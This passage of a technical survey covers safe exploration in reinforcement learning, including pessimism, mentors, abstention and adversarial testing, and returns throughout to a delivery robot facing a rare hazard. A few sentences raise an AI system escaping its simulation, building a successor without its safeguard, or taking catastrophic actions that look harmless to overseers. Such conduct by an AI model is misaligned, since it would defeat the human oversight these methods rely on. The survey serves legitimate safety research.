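The wavelength determines which situations the method treats as similar. If the robot's sensors give similar readings for ordinary ground and the rough ground on the short route, the method will treat the rough ground as familiar.

Methods that give the agent an extra reward for reaching rarely visited states have a different weakness. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the agent receives this reward only after visiting a state, so the reward encourages it to return but not to go there for the first time. They call the missing property first-visit optimism. Their method trains a group of networks to reproduce fixed random value functions. The networks' errors shrink for actions the agent has tried and stay large for the rest. Before choosing, the agent adds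 the largest error for each action to its value estimate for that action.

Wahab and colleagues tested this on a grid with 1,275 reachable states and no rewards. Their agent visited every state over 10,000 episodes, while two methods based on extra rewards quickly reached about 300 states and then found few new ones. Visiting every state is a great improvement for finding a hidden goal, but their agent would also have entered any trap among those states.

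### The case for pessimism

The argument for optimism reverses when an agent learns only from a fixed record, such as a log of trips by human drivers. The agent can't correct an overestimate by trying the action during training, and because it picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to pick actions whose estimates are too high.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of results from 2018 to 2025, describes coverage as the main constraint on learning from a fixed record. Coverage is how well the record includes the states and actions that the new policy would use. An exploring agent creates its own coverage, but an agent with a fixed record has to work with the coverage it has and be pessimistic about the rest. If the record leaves out something the new policy depends on, more data of the same kind cannot guarantee an improvement without further assumptions.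 Steier recommends estimating coverage before deployment and not deploying the policy if coverage is poor.

Sun and colleagues tested pessimism on fixed records of 10,000 steps from simulated walking and hopping robots. They added a constant to every reward, which is equivalent to starting with lower value estimates. This improved learning in all of their main experiments, while subtracting a constant made it worse. They usually added 8, which with γ = 0.99 is equivalent to starting the estimates at −800, but the best constant varied by task. On one hopping task, a constant of only 1 was enough and larger ones gave worse results, while a walking task went better with 50.

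A low initial estimate protects the agent only from actions missing from the log. Suppose a log contains 10,000 safe trips and 20 short ones, all without a fault. If the robot replays the log often enough, its estimate for the short route will approach 2 wherever it started. To be effective, pessimism has to depend on the number of trips. By the rule of three, 20 fault-free trips are compatible with a fault rate as high as 3 in 20. A robot that assumes the worst rate in this range values the short route at 2 − 5,000 × 3/20 = −748, and avoids it until the log contains 15,000 fault-free short trips.

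Pessimism protects the robot on the original short route. On the variant, it keeps the robot off a short route worth 1.95, so the robot adds no short trips to the log. *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that pessimism makes the first deployment safer but also prevents the agent from collecting the data that would let a later version improve.

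They propose exploring at the edge of what is familiar. They train a policy in a simulator with two extra rewards, one for approaching a chosen level of uncertainty and one for moving along the line where uncertainty stays at that level. Without the second reward, the agent tends to stop at one point on the edge and learn nothing more. The policy stays fixed during deployment, so engineers can test its behaviour beforehand. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the agent circled an uncertain region without going deep into it and still reached its goal.

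Roknilamouki and colleagues specified the uncertainty in this task with a formula, and their analysis assumes that the uncertainty estimate is never lower than the simulator's true error. That is hard to achieve when the hazard is rare. After 1,000 clean trips, the short route is among the places the robot knows best, so a measure of uncertainty based on familiarity would put it well inside the edge.

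### Learning to be cautious about the unfamiliar

Starting every value estimate at the same low number makes an agent equally wary of everything. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) tried to produce caution only where the agent lacks experience, without telling it which actions are safe. In their first task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses among eleven actions. Ten of them each name a digit and earn 1 if correct and 0 if not. The eleventh, which the experimenters think of as asking for help, always earns 0.25. After training, the agent sees pictures of clothing or letters and receives no further rewards.

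The sensible response to a picture of a boot is to ask for help, but an agent with a single network did so less than 2 percent of the time, because at least one of its ten other value estimates nearly always happened to be high.

The cautious agent used many networks, each with different random starting weights. Training made their predictions similar on digits, but the predictions still differed on unfamiliar pictures. The agent repeatedly drew N of these networks, averaged the k lowest predictions, and adjusted its policy to raise that average. With k = 1 and N = 20, it asked for help on 89 percent of the clothing pictures and 68 percent of the letters. Many of the letters it didn't ask about, such as o, s and l, look like digits. On familiar digits, it asked less than 2 percent of the time and was about as accurate as the other agents.

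Those figures come from computing a separate policy for each picture. When the agent had to find one policy for a whole collection, the rate fell to 29 percent for clothing and to between 3 and 6 percent for letters. In a version with slightly noisy rewards, agents trained on 1 percent of the digits showed no caution. They had not seen enough to learn that asking for help reliably earns a reward, so agents need a lot of ordinary experience to develop this kind of caution.

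A driving task on a small grid more closely resembles the delivery robot's problem. During training, obstacles appeared only beside the road, and the penalty for hitting one increased with speed. In the test, obstacles also appeared on the road. Agents without caution almost always drove at full speed, as they had in training. The cautious agents drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds. Some of their networks had generalised from collisions beside the road to collisions on it, and the agents gave weight to those networks' pessimistic predictions.

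This worked because training included a similar harm and because the new situation looked new. Neither is true of the short route, because the robot has never had a fault anywhere and each clean trip brings all its networks' predictions closer to 2. Mohammedalamen and colleagues also limited their method to uncertainty about rewards and assumed that the agent knows exactly where each action leads.

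### A trap behind the better option

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested agents on a hazard much more like the robot's. Their task is a bandit, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, in a situation that never changes. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. Some worlds are safe, but in a risky world the 0.7 arm is also a trap that sometimes causes a loss of 1,000. The reported regrets correspond to runs of 100 pulls, with a 1 percent chance of the loss on each pull of the trap arm.

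A Bayesian agent in this task needs a prior probability that the world is risky, but the infra-Bayesian agent does not. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy helped to develop, lets an agent consider several possibilities without assigning them probabilities, and choose the action with the best worst case. The agent in this experiment treated the safe and risky worlds this way, but used ordinary probabilities for which arm gives more reward.

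| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Runs with the large loss | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agent with the badly wrong prior kept pulling the trap arm, and it suffered the large loss in 65 percent of runs. Thompson sampling, which explores by acting on a randomly drawn hypothesis instead of the average, reduced this only to 64.5 percent. But a greedy Bayesian agent with the correct prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage was protection against a wrong prior, so a designer who already had a good prior would gain nothing from it.

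In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent almost always pulled the worse arm. It lost about 0.4 per pull, more than half of the better arm's reward, to avoid a trap that was usually absent. Compared with a Bayesian agent whose prior was 1 percent, it lost about 39 more in a safe world and about 600 less in a risky one. Based on these medians, the infra-Bayesian agent does better overall if more than about one world in 16 is risky.

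When Aryal and colleagues wrote the hypotheses, they specified for both kinds of agent that a trap might exist, how large the loss would be, and that the trap would be on the higher-reward arm. A designer who suspects the short route can do something similar by setting only that route's initial estimate to −2,498, its value under the uniform prior. A designer with no such suspicion has no reason to give the two routes different estimates. With any shared initial estimate, the robot behaves the same way whether faults occur once in 1,000 trips or once in 100,000. The shared estimate controls how readily the robot tries things but contains no information about which route is dangerous.

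## Protecting against harm that cannot be undone

Suppose the delivery robot is due to make 10,000 trips, each earning a reward of 1, and a wrong turn could wedge it behind a cabinet for good. If it gets stuck on trip 100, it loses 9,900 in future reward, 99 times what it would lose on trip 9,900. The early trips are also when it has learned least about where the traps are.

Postponing exploration does not solve this, because the possible gain shrinks at the same rate as the possible loss. Suppose the robot can try an unknown route that either traps it or turns out to be worth 1.95 on every later trip, and that one try reveals which. With 9,900 trips left, it could lose 9,900 or gain about 9,400. With 100 left, it could lose 100 or gain 95. In both cases, the expected gain exceeds the expected loss only if the chance of a trap is below about 49 percent. Postponing helps only if the robot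 learns about the route while it waits, without taking it.

Discounting can make the agent disregard most of the loss. If each trip of delay multiplies a reward by γ = 0.99, the robot values all its future trips together at about 100. Losing its freedom on trip 100 would therefore count as a loss of about 100 to the robot, while its owner would lose 9,900.

### How standard guarantees avoid the problem

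Resets, bounded rewards and a way back from every state all limit how much an agent can lose through ignorance, so the loss matters little if the agent runs for long enough.

A proof in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* depends on the agent being able to recover from its mistakes. It concerns ergodic environments, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The policy in the proof acts at random for a while, estimates where each action leads, and then follows the best plan according to those estimates. The random phase is short compared with the time that follows, so the reward lost in it hardly affects the total. If a random action could lead into a trap, the loss would continue after the phase ended and the argument would fail. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) covers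 a much wider range of environments, but one of its main theorems needs a similar condition, that the environment be "recoverable".

Another way to avoid the problem is to judge the agent only from its current position, however it got there. Researchers call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment it might face, the following gap shrinks to zero with probability 1:

V\*(history) − V^π(history) → 0

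Here V\* is the value of the best possible policy from now on, given everything that has happened so far, and V^π is the value of the agent's own policy. Once the agent is in a trap, even the best policy can do no better than the agent does, so the gap is zero and the agent counts as optimal. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), which introduced the definition, points out that this holds even for an agent that actively headed for an inescapable "hell". Regret measured from the start would include the full loss of entering the trap.

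### Why an agent that tries everything is eventually destroyed

Asymptotic optimality is therefore a lenient standard, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent sure to meet it is still in serious danger. Their theorem applies to agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that, in the real environment, no course of action leads to near-maximum rewards forever (the "No Heaven" assumption).

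Under these conditions, the probability is 1 that any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either is destroyed or permanently loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that can act freely in the real world can normally find some way to destroy itself.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the agent tries some behaviour, such as driving towards the stairs at full speed, only four times, although it has endless opportunities to try it again. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the fifth attempt, after which every reward is the maximum. The agent never makes a fifth attempt, so its experience, and therefore its behaviour, is the same in both environments.

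In the second environment, the best possible value is 1 at every opportunity, because one more attempt would lead to heaven. The agent's value stays below 1 by the No Heaven assumption, and the gap never closes, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal there. The second environment is computable, so this contradicts the assumption that the agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.

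An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore repeat every behaviour endlessly, in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. If one of those behaviours destroys it with probability at least ε each time, its chance of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − ε)^k, which shrinks to zero as k grows. With ε = 1 percent, the chance is at most 37 percent after 100 attempts and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000.

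The theorem gives no timescale for this, and an agent might run for a very long time before it happens. It also applies only to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. As a child, one of the three researchers could not rule out that he would fly if he jumped from high enough up. He never tested the idea, so he could not claim to be asymptotically optimal.

The theorem may not apply to a Bayesian agent that simply maximises its expected reward, because such an agent may stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent initially assigns a 50 percent probability to the switch never happening. Trying the second action once at the very beginning is worthwhile, with an expected value of about 0.59, against 0.5 for staying with the first. If the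 agent instead tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability it assigns to the switch ever happening falls to 1 in 103, and it never tries again.

Such an agent's safety depends on its prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that for any agent of this type, there is an environment in which its first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven.

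### The "Heaven or Hell" problem

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the general difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent faces two actions it has never tried. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and nothing indicates which is which. In an early version from *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the agent's first output decides whether all later rewards are 1 or 0. Kosoy's two environments with swapped actions have the same structure.

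If a coin toss decides which action is the good one, every method picks the wrong one half the time. With rewards of 1 and 0 over T steps, the average loss is about T/2. In Liaw and Plaut's version, one action is boundlessly good and the other boundlessly bad, so the possible loss has no limit. Better planning or more computing power would not help, because the agent has no information about which action is good. Optimistic exploration does not help either, because it rates both actions equally highly.

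Any guarantee therefore requires a further assumption. Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions in earlier work into three kinds: every error is recoverable, the agent has prior knowledge of the danger, or the agent can get help. Prior knowledge might be an exact list of forbidden actions, a policy already known to be safe, or, more loosely, imagined catastrophes in the training data. Relying on prior knowledge works well when the designer knows what the dangers are.

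A trainer can also make errors recoverable for a while by using a simulator or a padded room. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents arranging a child's surroundings so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. The child is supposed to leave home with beliefs accurate enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. Plaut and colleagues object that a sufficiently general agent will still meet situations after deployment that its training never included. It then needs help or a safe way to do nothing.

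### Letting a mentor do the exploring

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves all exploration to a mentor. Most of the time, it takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its current beliefs. When it needs to explore, it hands control to the mentor for a while and watches what happens.

Mentee decides when to hand control to its mentor by calculating how much it expects to learn from doing so. It starts with a prior over possible environments and another over the rules the mentor might be following. It then estimates how much a period under the mentor's control would change these beliefs, and the larger the expected change, the more likely it is to defer. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of deferring falls to zero over time. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as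 the mentor.

The test environment was a 10-by-10 grid with walls, dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and traps that gave −30 at every step forever. Each cell had a 20 percent chance of containing a trap. The mentor used the traps' locations to avoid them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than this mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7 percent of steps, plus or minus 2.5 percentage points.

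Mentee was safe in the grid because its mentor had a complete map of the traps. The mentor did not need to be good at the task, which is an advantage because a safe but mediocre mentor is easier to find than an expert. A mentor also does not have to recognise every danger. A person may never do something very dangerous simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, even if they could not identify it as dangerous. Where a supervisor can recognise dangerous actions as they come up, Cohen and colleagues consider it better to let the supervisor block them, which interrupts the agent less.

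The guarantee covers only Mentee's exploration. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it can still generalise badly and destroy itself. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* addresses this gap by giving the agent a prior that allows for an enormous negative reward, although the real rewards lie between 0 and 1. When something happens for the first time, the agent cannot rule out receiving that negative reward forever after, so its expected value drops. If the value reaches −1 or less, a mentor takes over.

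If the imagined penalty is large enough, the agent acting on its own will never cause an event that has a short description unless a mentor has caused it first. The necessary penalty doubles with every extra bit in the event's description, and a larger penalty makes the agent more conservative. The agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it avoids harmless things that its mentors have never done, including performing better than they ever could. The agent is also impossible to compute exactly, and it might build a successor that lacks the safeguard.

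In theory, the agent's reliance on its mentors shrinks to zero, but slowly. In the main proof, the agent hands control to a mentor for exploration with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, for a period of ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, after a million steps, these periods would last about 230 steps and be separated by about 100 steps of independence, so a mentor would still be in control about 70 percent of the time.

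### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Both of these agents need a prior over every environment they might be in, and a real robot cannot feasibly update such a prior. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the prior with a measure of how similar two situations are.

In the model, the agent receives an input at each step, such as a camera image, and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent's score is the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of surviving the whole run. Because small risks compound, a robot that survives each trip with probability 99.99 percent has only a 37 percent chance of surviving 10,000 trips. Regret is the mentor's chance of surviving the whole run minus the agent's. The aim is for regret to approach zero as runs get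 longer, while the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of steps. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

This is impossible without further assumptions. Suppose the robot makes a million trips over 10,000 kinds of ground. On each kind, one of two actions is right, and advice about one kind doesn't help with the others. A robot that asks only a few hundred times has to guess on nearly every trip, and about half its guesses are wrong. If a wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the robot's chance of surviving half a million of them is a few in a million, even if the mentor would have survived for certain. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, every agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the run gets longer.

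They escape this result with two assumptions. One is that the mentor follows a rule from a known set that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense, where mistakes are harmless. The other is local generalization, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, and μ(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe on that input. If the agent faces x but takes the mentor's action for a similar input x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the chance under π(x) by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′.

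The algorithm gives a weight to each rule that the mentor might be following, and lowers the weight of rules that disagree with the mentor's answers. At each step it picks a rule at random, favoring those with higher weights, and looks up the action that rule recommends. It then finds the most similar past input for which the mentor gave that same action. If that input is too different from the current one, the agent asks for help again. The weights keep the number of wrong actions low and the distance check limits how dangerous each one can be, which together bring total regret towards zero.

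The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to environments in which actions change what happens next, with no resets and no way back from some states. It compares the total rewards that the agent and the mentor earn when run separately from the same starting point. This measure penalizes falling into traps, since an agent that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of T − 1.

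The proof splits regret into two parts, one from the agent ending up in worse situations than the mentor and one from it acting worse in the situations it reaches. An algorithm that avoids catastrophe nearly as well as its mentor keeps both parts small. Regret and the number of questions then both grow more slowly than T, so the agent approaches the mentor's performance while becoming self-sufficient. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for environments with infinitely many states and irreversible actions.

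The weak point is the measure of similarity. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, advice about one spot could be badly wrong for the other. They answer that a better description of the X-rays would place the two spots far apart. That is true, but building such a description requires knowing about the jump, and nobody has that knowledge for a hazard that no one has encountered. They also acknowledge that the algorithm needs to measure distances perfectly, and that reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is still an open problem.

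The delivery robot will not ask about rough ground that looks ordinary on camera. The algorithm also isn't given L, so where safe and deadly situations lie close together, its guarantee gets weaker but it doesn't ask more often.

A mentor may also be wrong about a rare hazard. Someone who has taken the original short route 1,000 times without a fault might well recommend it. The robot would then have zero regret relative to its mentor, even though both would be taking a route worth −3.

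Good mentors are also scarce. If each robot in a fleet of 1,000 deferred as often as Mentee did in the grid, an average of 67 would be under a mentor's control at any moment. Liaw and Plaut argue that it may become impractical for humans to supervise every deployed system as the number of systems grows, and that an agent may have to behave safely on its own until help arrives.

### Abstaining when no mentor is available

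Liaw and Plaut let the agent do nothing. The agent already has a policy that works well in familiar situations. For each input, it either commits by following that policy or abstains and receives a reward of 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent learns nothing about committing while it abstains.

Each input is a list of n numbers, and its distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. Committing is profitable at the origin itself. The guarantee depends on a Lipschitz assumption, which limits how fast the reward r for committing can change:

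|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

A slightly unfamiliar input can therefore be only slightly worse than a familiar one, and disasters can happen only far from the origin.

An agent that always commits on its first input can have infinite expected regret. The proof uses a reward of 1 − L‖x‖ and a distribution in which extreme inputs are so common that the average distance from the origin is infinite. Abstaining earns 0, so the expected regret from committing is at least L times the average distance, minus 1. Standard algorithms that start by trying every action once take this risk.

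The option not to commit does not make the Heaven or Hell problem solvable. Suppose that every input lies at distance T from the origin, where T is the number of rounds, and that a coin toss decides between two worlds. Committing always earns 1 in the good world and always loses LT − 1 in the bad one. An agent that ever commits loses at least (LT − 1)/2 on average, because half the time it is in the bad world. An agent that never commits misses out on T in the good world, which is T/2 on average. In both cases the loss grows in proportion to T.

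The algorithm works between these extremes. It always abstains if the input is further than ln T from the origin. It divides the region within that distance into small cells and commits in each one until it can conclude from the results, with high confidence, that committing there loses reward on average. The cutoff limits how much reward a single commitment can lose. In a run of 500,000 rounds, the cutoff is about 13.1, so with L = 1 a commitment inside it loses at most about 13, apart from random noise.

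Liaw and Plaut simulated runs of up to 500,000 rounds, with ten random seeds each and one-dimensional inputs. The inputs came from either a Gaussian distribution, where practically none lie beyond the cutoff, or a Cauchy distribution, where about 5 percent do. The reward for committing was either always 1 or 1 − |x|.

A standard algorithm without caution did well in three of the four combinations. It failed badly with Cauchy inputs and a reward of 1 − |x|, where the agent can lose more on a single extreme input than it earns in thousands of rounds. The cautious algorithm did well in all four. Always abstaining in the case where the standard algorithm failed would forgo about 140,000 in reward over 500,000 rounds, because the agent would never collect the rewards near the origin. Caution reduced the agent's reward when committing was always safe. With Cauchy inputs, abstaining beyond the cutoff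 forgoes about 24,000 of a possible 500,000.

These results are for one dimension, and the guarantees weaken quickly as the number of dimensions, n, increases. The main term in the regret bound for abstaining grows as T^((n+1)/(n+2)). In the 2025 paper on asking for help, the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Both guarantees weaken because the agent has to gather experience throughout an n-dimensional space, and the number of cells needed to cover that space grows exponentially with n.

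| Dimensions of the input | Rounds until average regret falls to 0.1, abstaining | Steps until the agent asks on 10% of steps, with a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 5 | 10 million | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 1 trillion | 10²² |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms, which weaken the guarantees further. In one dimension, the bound for abstaining also contains a factor of (ln T)². Even if all the constants equal 1, that factor keeps the bound above T, where it guarantees nothing, until about 25 million rounds. The simulations did much better than the bound guarantees, but a camera image has thousands of dimensions, and neither the bound nor the simulations give much reason for confidence with so many.

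The algorithm would not protect the robot from the short route either. The route looks familiar, so the robot would keep committing until the first fault, and if that fault destroyed it, it could not apply the lesson. The Lipschitz assumption rules out this situation by requiring danger to increase gradually with unfamiliarity. Liaw and Plaut also note that no error in their model is irreparable, since a long enough run can make up for any single loss. A different model would be needed to study traps, which are errors an agent can never recover from.

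Finally, abstaining has to be safe. A robot can safely stay in its depot, but one that stops halfway across a road can cause the accident the rule was supposed to prevent. So can a car that brakes in the fast lane whenever it sees something unfamiliar. The car would have to pull over instead, which takes several correct actions in a situation it has just classed as unfamiliar.

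## Finding hazards before the agent meets them

A mentor and the option to abstain don't protect the robot on the short route, because nothing about the ground prompts it to ask for help or stop. Its designers could instead look for the fault in advance, somewhere it does no damage, and train the robot on what they find.

### A judge for imagined trips

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a general form of this idea in 2016. His version needs a judge who can decide whether a transcript, the record of what an agent observed and did in one episode, is catastrophic. The judge can label invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can start before the agent takes its first real step. Once the agent is acting in the world, it has no time to consult the judge, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as failure.

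Before each real episode, the designer hardens an ordinary learning algorithm as follows:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment and have the judge label the transcripts.
2. If a transcript is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and go back to step 1.
3. If none is, start the real episode.

Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a reward of −1 is worse than anything else the agent receives. The loop ends because the agent learns from each transcript added in step 2, and a competent learner makes only a limited number of catastrophic mistakes before it finds the best policy that avoids them. How rare the danger is doesn't matter, since the search covers a one-in-a-billion environment as surely as a common one.

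The search is difficult because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of an episode. If the robot's sensors can give 10 different readings at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences. A computer that checked a billion per second would need about 3,000 years to check them all, and a camera can give far more than 10 different readings at each step.

Christiano's less demanding substitute is a game against an adversary, a second program that chooses what the agent observes. The adversary earns +1 if the transcript is catastrophic and −1 if it is not. The agent trains on every game it loses, and starts the real episode only after winning a fixed number of games in a row. This protects the agent only from catastrophes that the adversary can find, and Christiano did not expect it to be enough on its own.

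The loop also needs at least one policy that never leads to catastrophe, whatever the environment does. No such policy exists if the environment can do anything and the judge looks only at outcomes. The ceiling could fall on the robot on either route, giving it −1 whatever it did. The designer therefore has to limit the possible environments or have the judge assess decisions. Christiano's judge condemns a transcript only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible. This is harder, because the judge has to recognise that the mistake was the choice of route, five steps before the fault. A very capable agent might also take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human, so Christiano wanted the judge to be a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the agent.

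Another drawback of the procedure is that it ignores how likely a fault is. The hardened delivery robot avoids the short route whether a fault happens there once in 1,000 trips or once in 100,000, because a fault is possible in both cases. That is sensible if a fault would be a catastrophe, but on the variant the robot gives up a route worth 1.95.

In an early experiment with people as the adversaries, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a system meant to continue a story by one sentence without any character being injured. One language model wrote the sentences and another, the classifier, rejected those that seemed to describe an injury. Contractors wrote passages that described an injury but that the classifier accepted, and the researchers retrained the classifier on them. They then added automatic paraphrases of these passages,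 followed by more passages that contractors wrote with a tool that suggested word substitutions.

After this training, contractors with the tool took an average of 26 minutes to find a failure, up from 13 for the original classifier. Contractors without the tool took 44 minutes, up from 20. The remaining failures were also milder. On ordinary story passages, the classifier missed two of 2,447 injuries both before and after the extra training, which is too few to show whether it had become safer there.

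### Guessing where the danger lies

Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, proposed replacing the exhaustive search with a guess about which situations are dangerous. The agent faces a bandit problem with two phases. In the exploration phase, it can choose catastrophic options without doing harm, because the situations are simulated or human overseers evaluate its choices without carrying them out. In the deployment phase, it uses a single option, which must almost always avoid catastrophe.

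Suppose an ordinary reward is at most b and a catastrophe costs 1/τ, where τ is a very small number that expresses how much risk is tolerable. The number of samples that a standard bandit algorithm needs grows with the square of the range of possible scores, (b + 1/τ)². Taylor's version draws extra samples from the situations thought to be dangerous, reweights them, and limits the penalty to a(b + ε). Here ε is the acceptable shortfall in average score, and a is the largest factor by which the guess understates any situation's share of the risk. The number of samples then grows with

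(b + a(b + ε))²

With b = 1, ε = 0.1 and a = 10, the largest penalty is 11, even if the full penalty for a catastrophe is a million. The limit does not change which options count as good enough, because any option within ε of the best under the limited penalty is also within ε of the best under the full one.

According to these formulas, the method needs about seven billion times fewer samples, but the comparison overstates its advantage. An agent could also test an option until it had gone enough trials without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, bounding the risk at one catastrophe in a million takes about three million trials without one, far fewer than the square of a million.

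The method requires a known distribution of situations in deployment, at least one risk-free option, and a guess that is roughly right for every option. If the designer's guess gives the rough ground no weight, *a* is infinite and the method guarantees nothing. Exploration must also be harmless, which it would not be if the AI system could escape its simulation.

### Learning from weaker agents

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to learn from an agent's training where to look for its failures. In one task, keeping a simulated humanoid standing, a typical agent trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who picked starting positions at random would need over 300,000 episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing a fall. Random testing could therefore take more episodes than training and still miss the problem.

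Agents fail more often early in training than they do later, but often in similar situations. Uesato and colleagues used these early failures to train a neural network that predicts the chance of failure from the starting conditions. Their adversary samples many possible starts, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats this until the agent fails.

For the humanoid, the median number of episodes needed to find a failure fell from 110,000 to 33, and the typical speed-up was 3,100-fold. The search took six minutes instead of 77 hours, though training the predictor took another 70 minutes. In a driving simulator, the median fell from 1,000 episodes to 5, with a typical speed-up of 198-fold. Replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures in training was less reliable. It found no failures in one of the five humanoid agents, which had learned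 to handle those conditions but could still fall from others.

To estimate the failure rate as well, Uesato and colleagues accepted each start with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure. For example, they accepted about one in 10 of the starts with a predicted chance of 1 in 100, and about one in 100 of those with a predicted chance of 1 in 10,000. They gave more weight to failures from rarely accepted starts, which keeps the estimate correct on average even when the predictions are poor, as long as no dangerous start has a predicted chance of zero. This method needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 percent confidence. In the driving task, it needed 750 instead of 11,000.

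But if the predictor badly underestimates the danger of some starts, most estimates will be too low and a few will be far too high. The predictor also can't help if the final agent fails in ways unlike anything in its earlier training.

The method would help the delivery robot if clumsy driving caused the faults, because a half-trained robot would have many more of them. But if the ground causes the faults regardless of the robot's skill, the half-trained robot also has only one fault in 1,000 trips on the short route, so its record provides no extra failures to learn from.

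### Making rare events common in a simulator

If the danger comes from the environment, a simulator can make it more frequent, and importance sampling can correct for the change. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, applied this to value estimates. Let ε be the real probability of the rare event and ε̂ the simulated one. The agent multiplies what it learns from each step by a weight:

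- ε/ε̂ if the rare event happened
- (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) if it did not

Suppose the simulator again produces faults on one trip in 10, which is 100 times the real rate on the short route. A trip with a fault gets a weight of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, and a clean trip gets 0.999/0.9 = 1.11. The total reward is 2 − 5,000 = −4,998 with a fault and 2 without one, so the weighted average is

0.1 × 0.01 × (−4,998) + 0.9 × 1.11 × 2 = −4.998 + 1.998 = −3

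This is the route's true value. Without the weights, the average would be −498.

| Route | Real fault rate | Simulated fault rate | Average without weights | Average with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | −498 | −3 |
| Short, variant | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | −3 | 1.95 |

In the second row, the simulator makes faults on the variant 100 times more likely, which raises the variant's fault rate to exactly that of the original short route. A robot trained there without the weights would reject the variant, even though it is a good route.

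To reduce the standard error of the estimate to 1, the robot would need about 25,000 trips at the real fault rate but only about 245 in the simulator. It would see about 25 faults either way. Frank and colleagues also adjust the simulated rate during learning so that it approaches the rare event's share of the total value. On the short route, faults contribute 4.998 and clean trips 1.998, ignoring the signs, so the best simulated rate is 71 percent. At that rate, about 40 trips would be enough.

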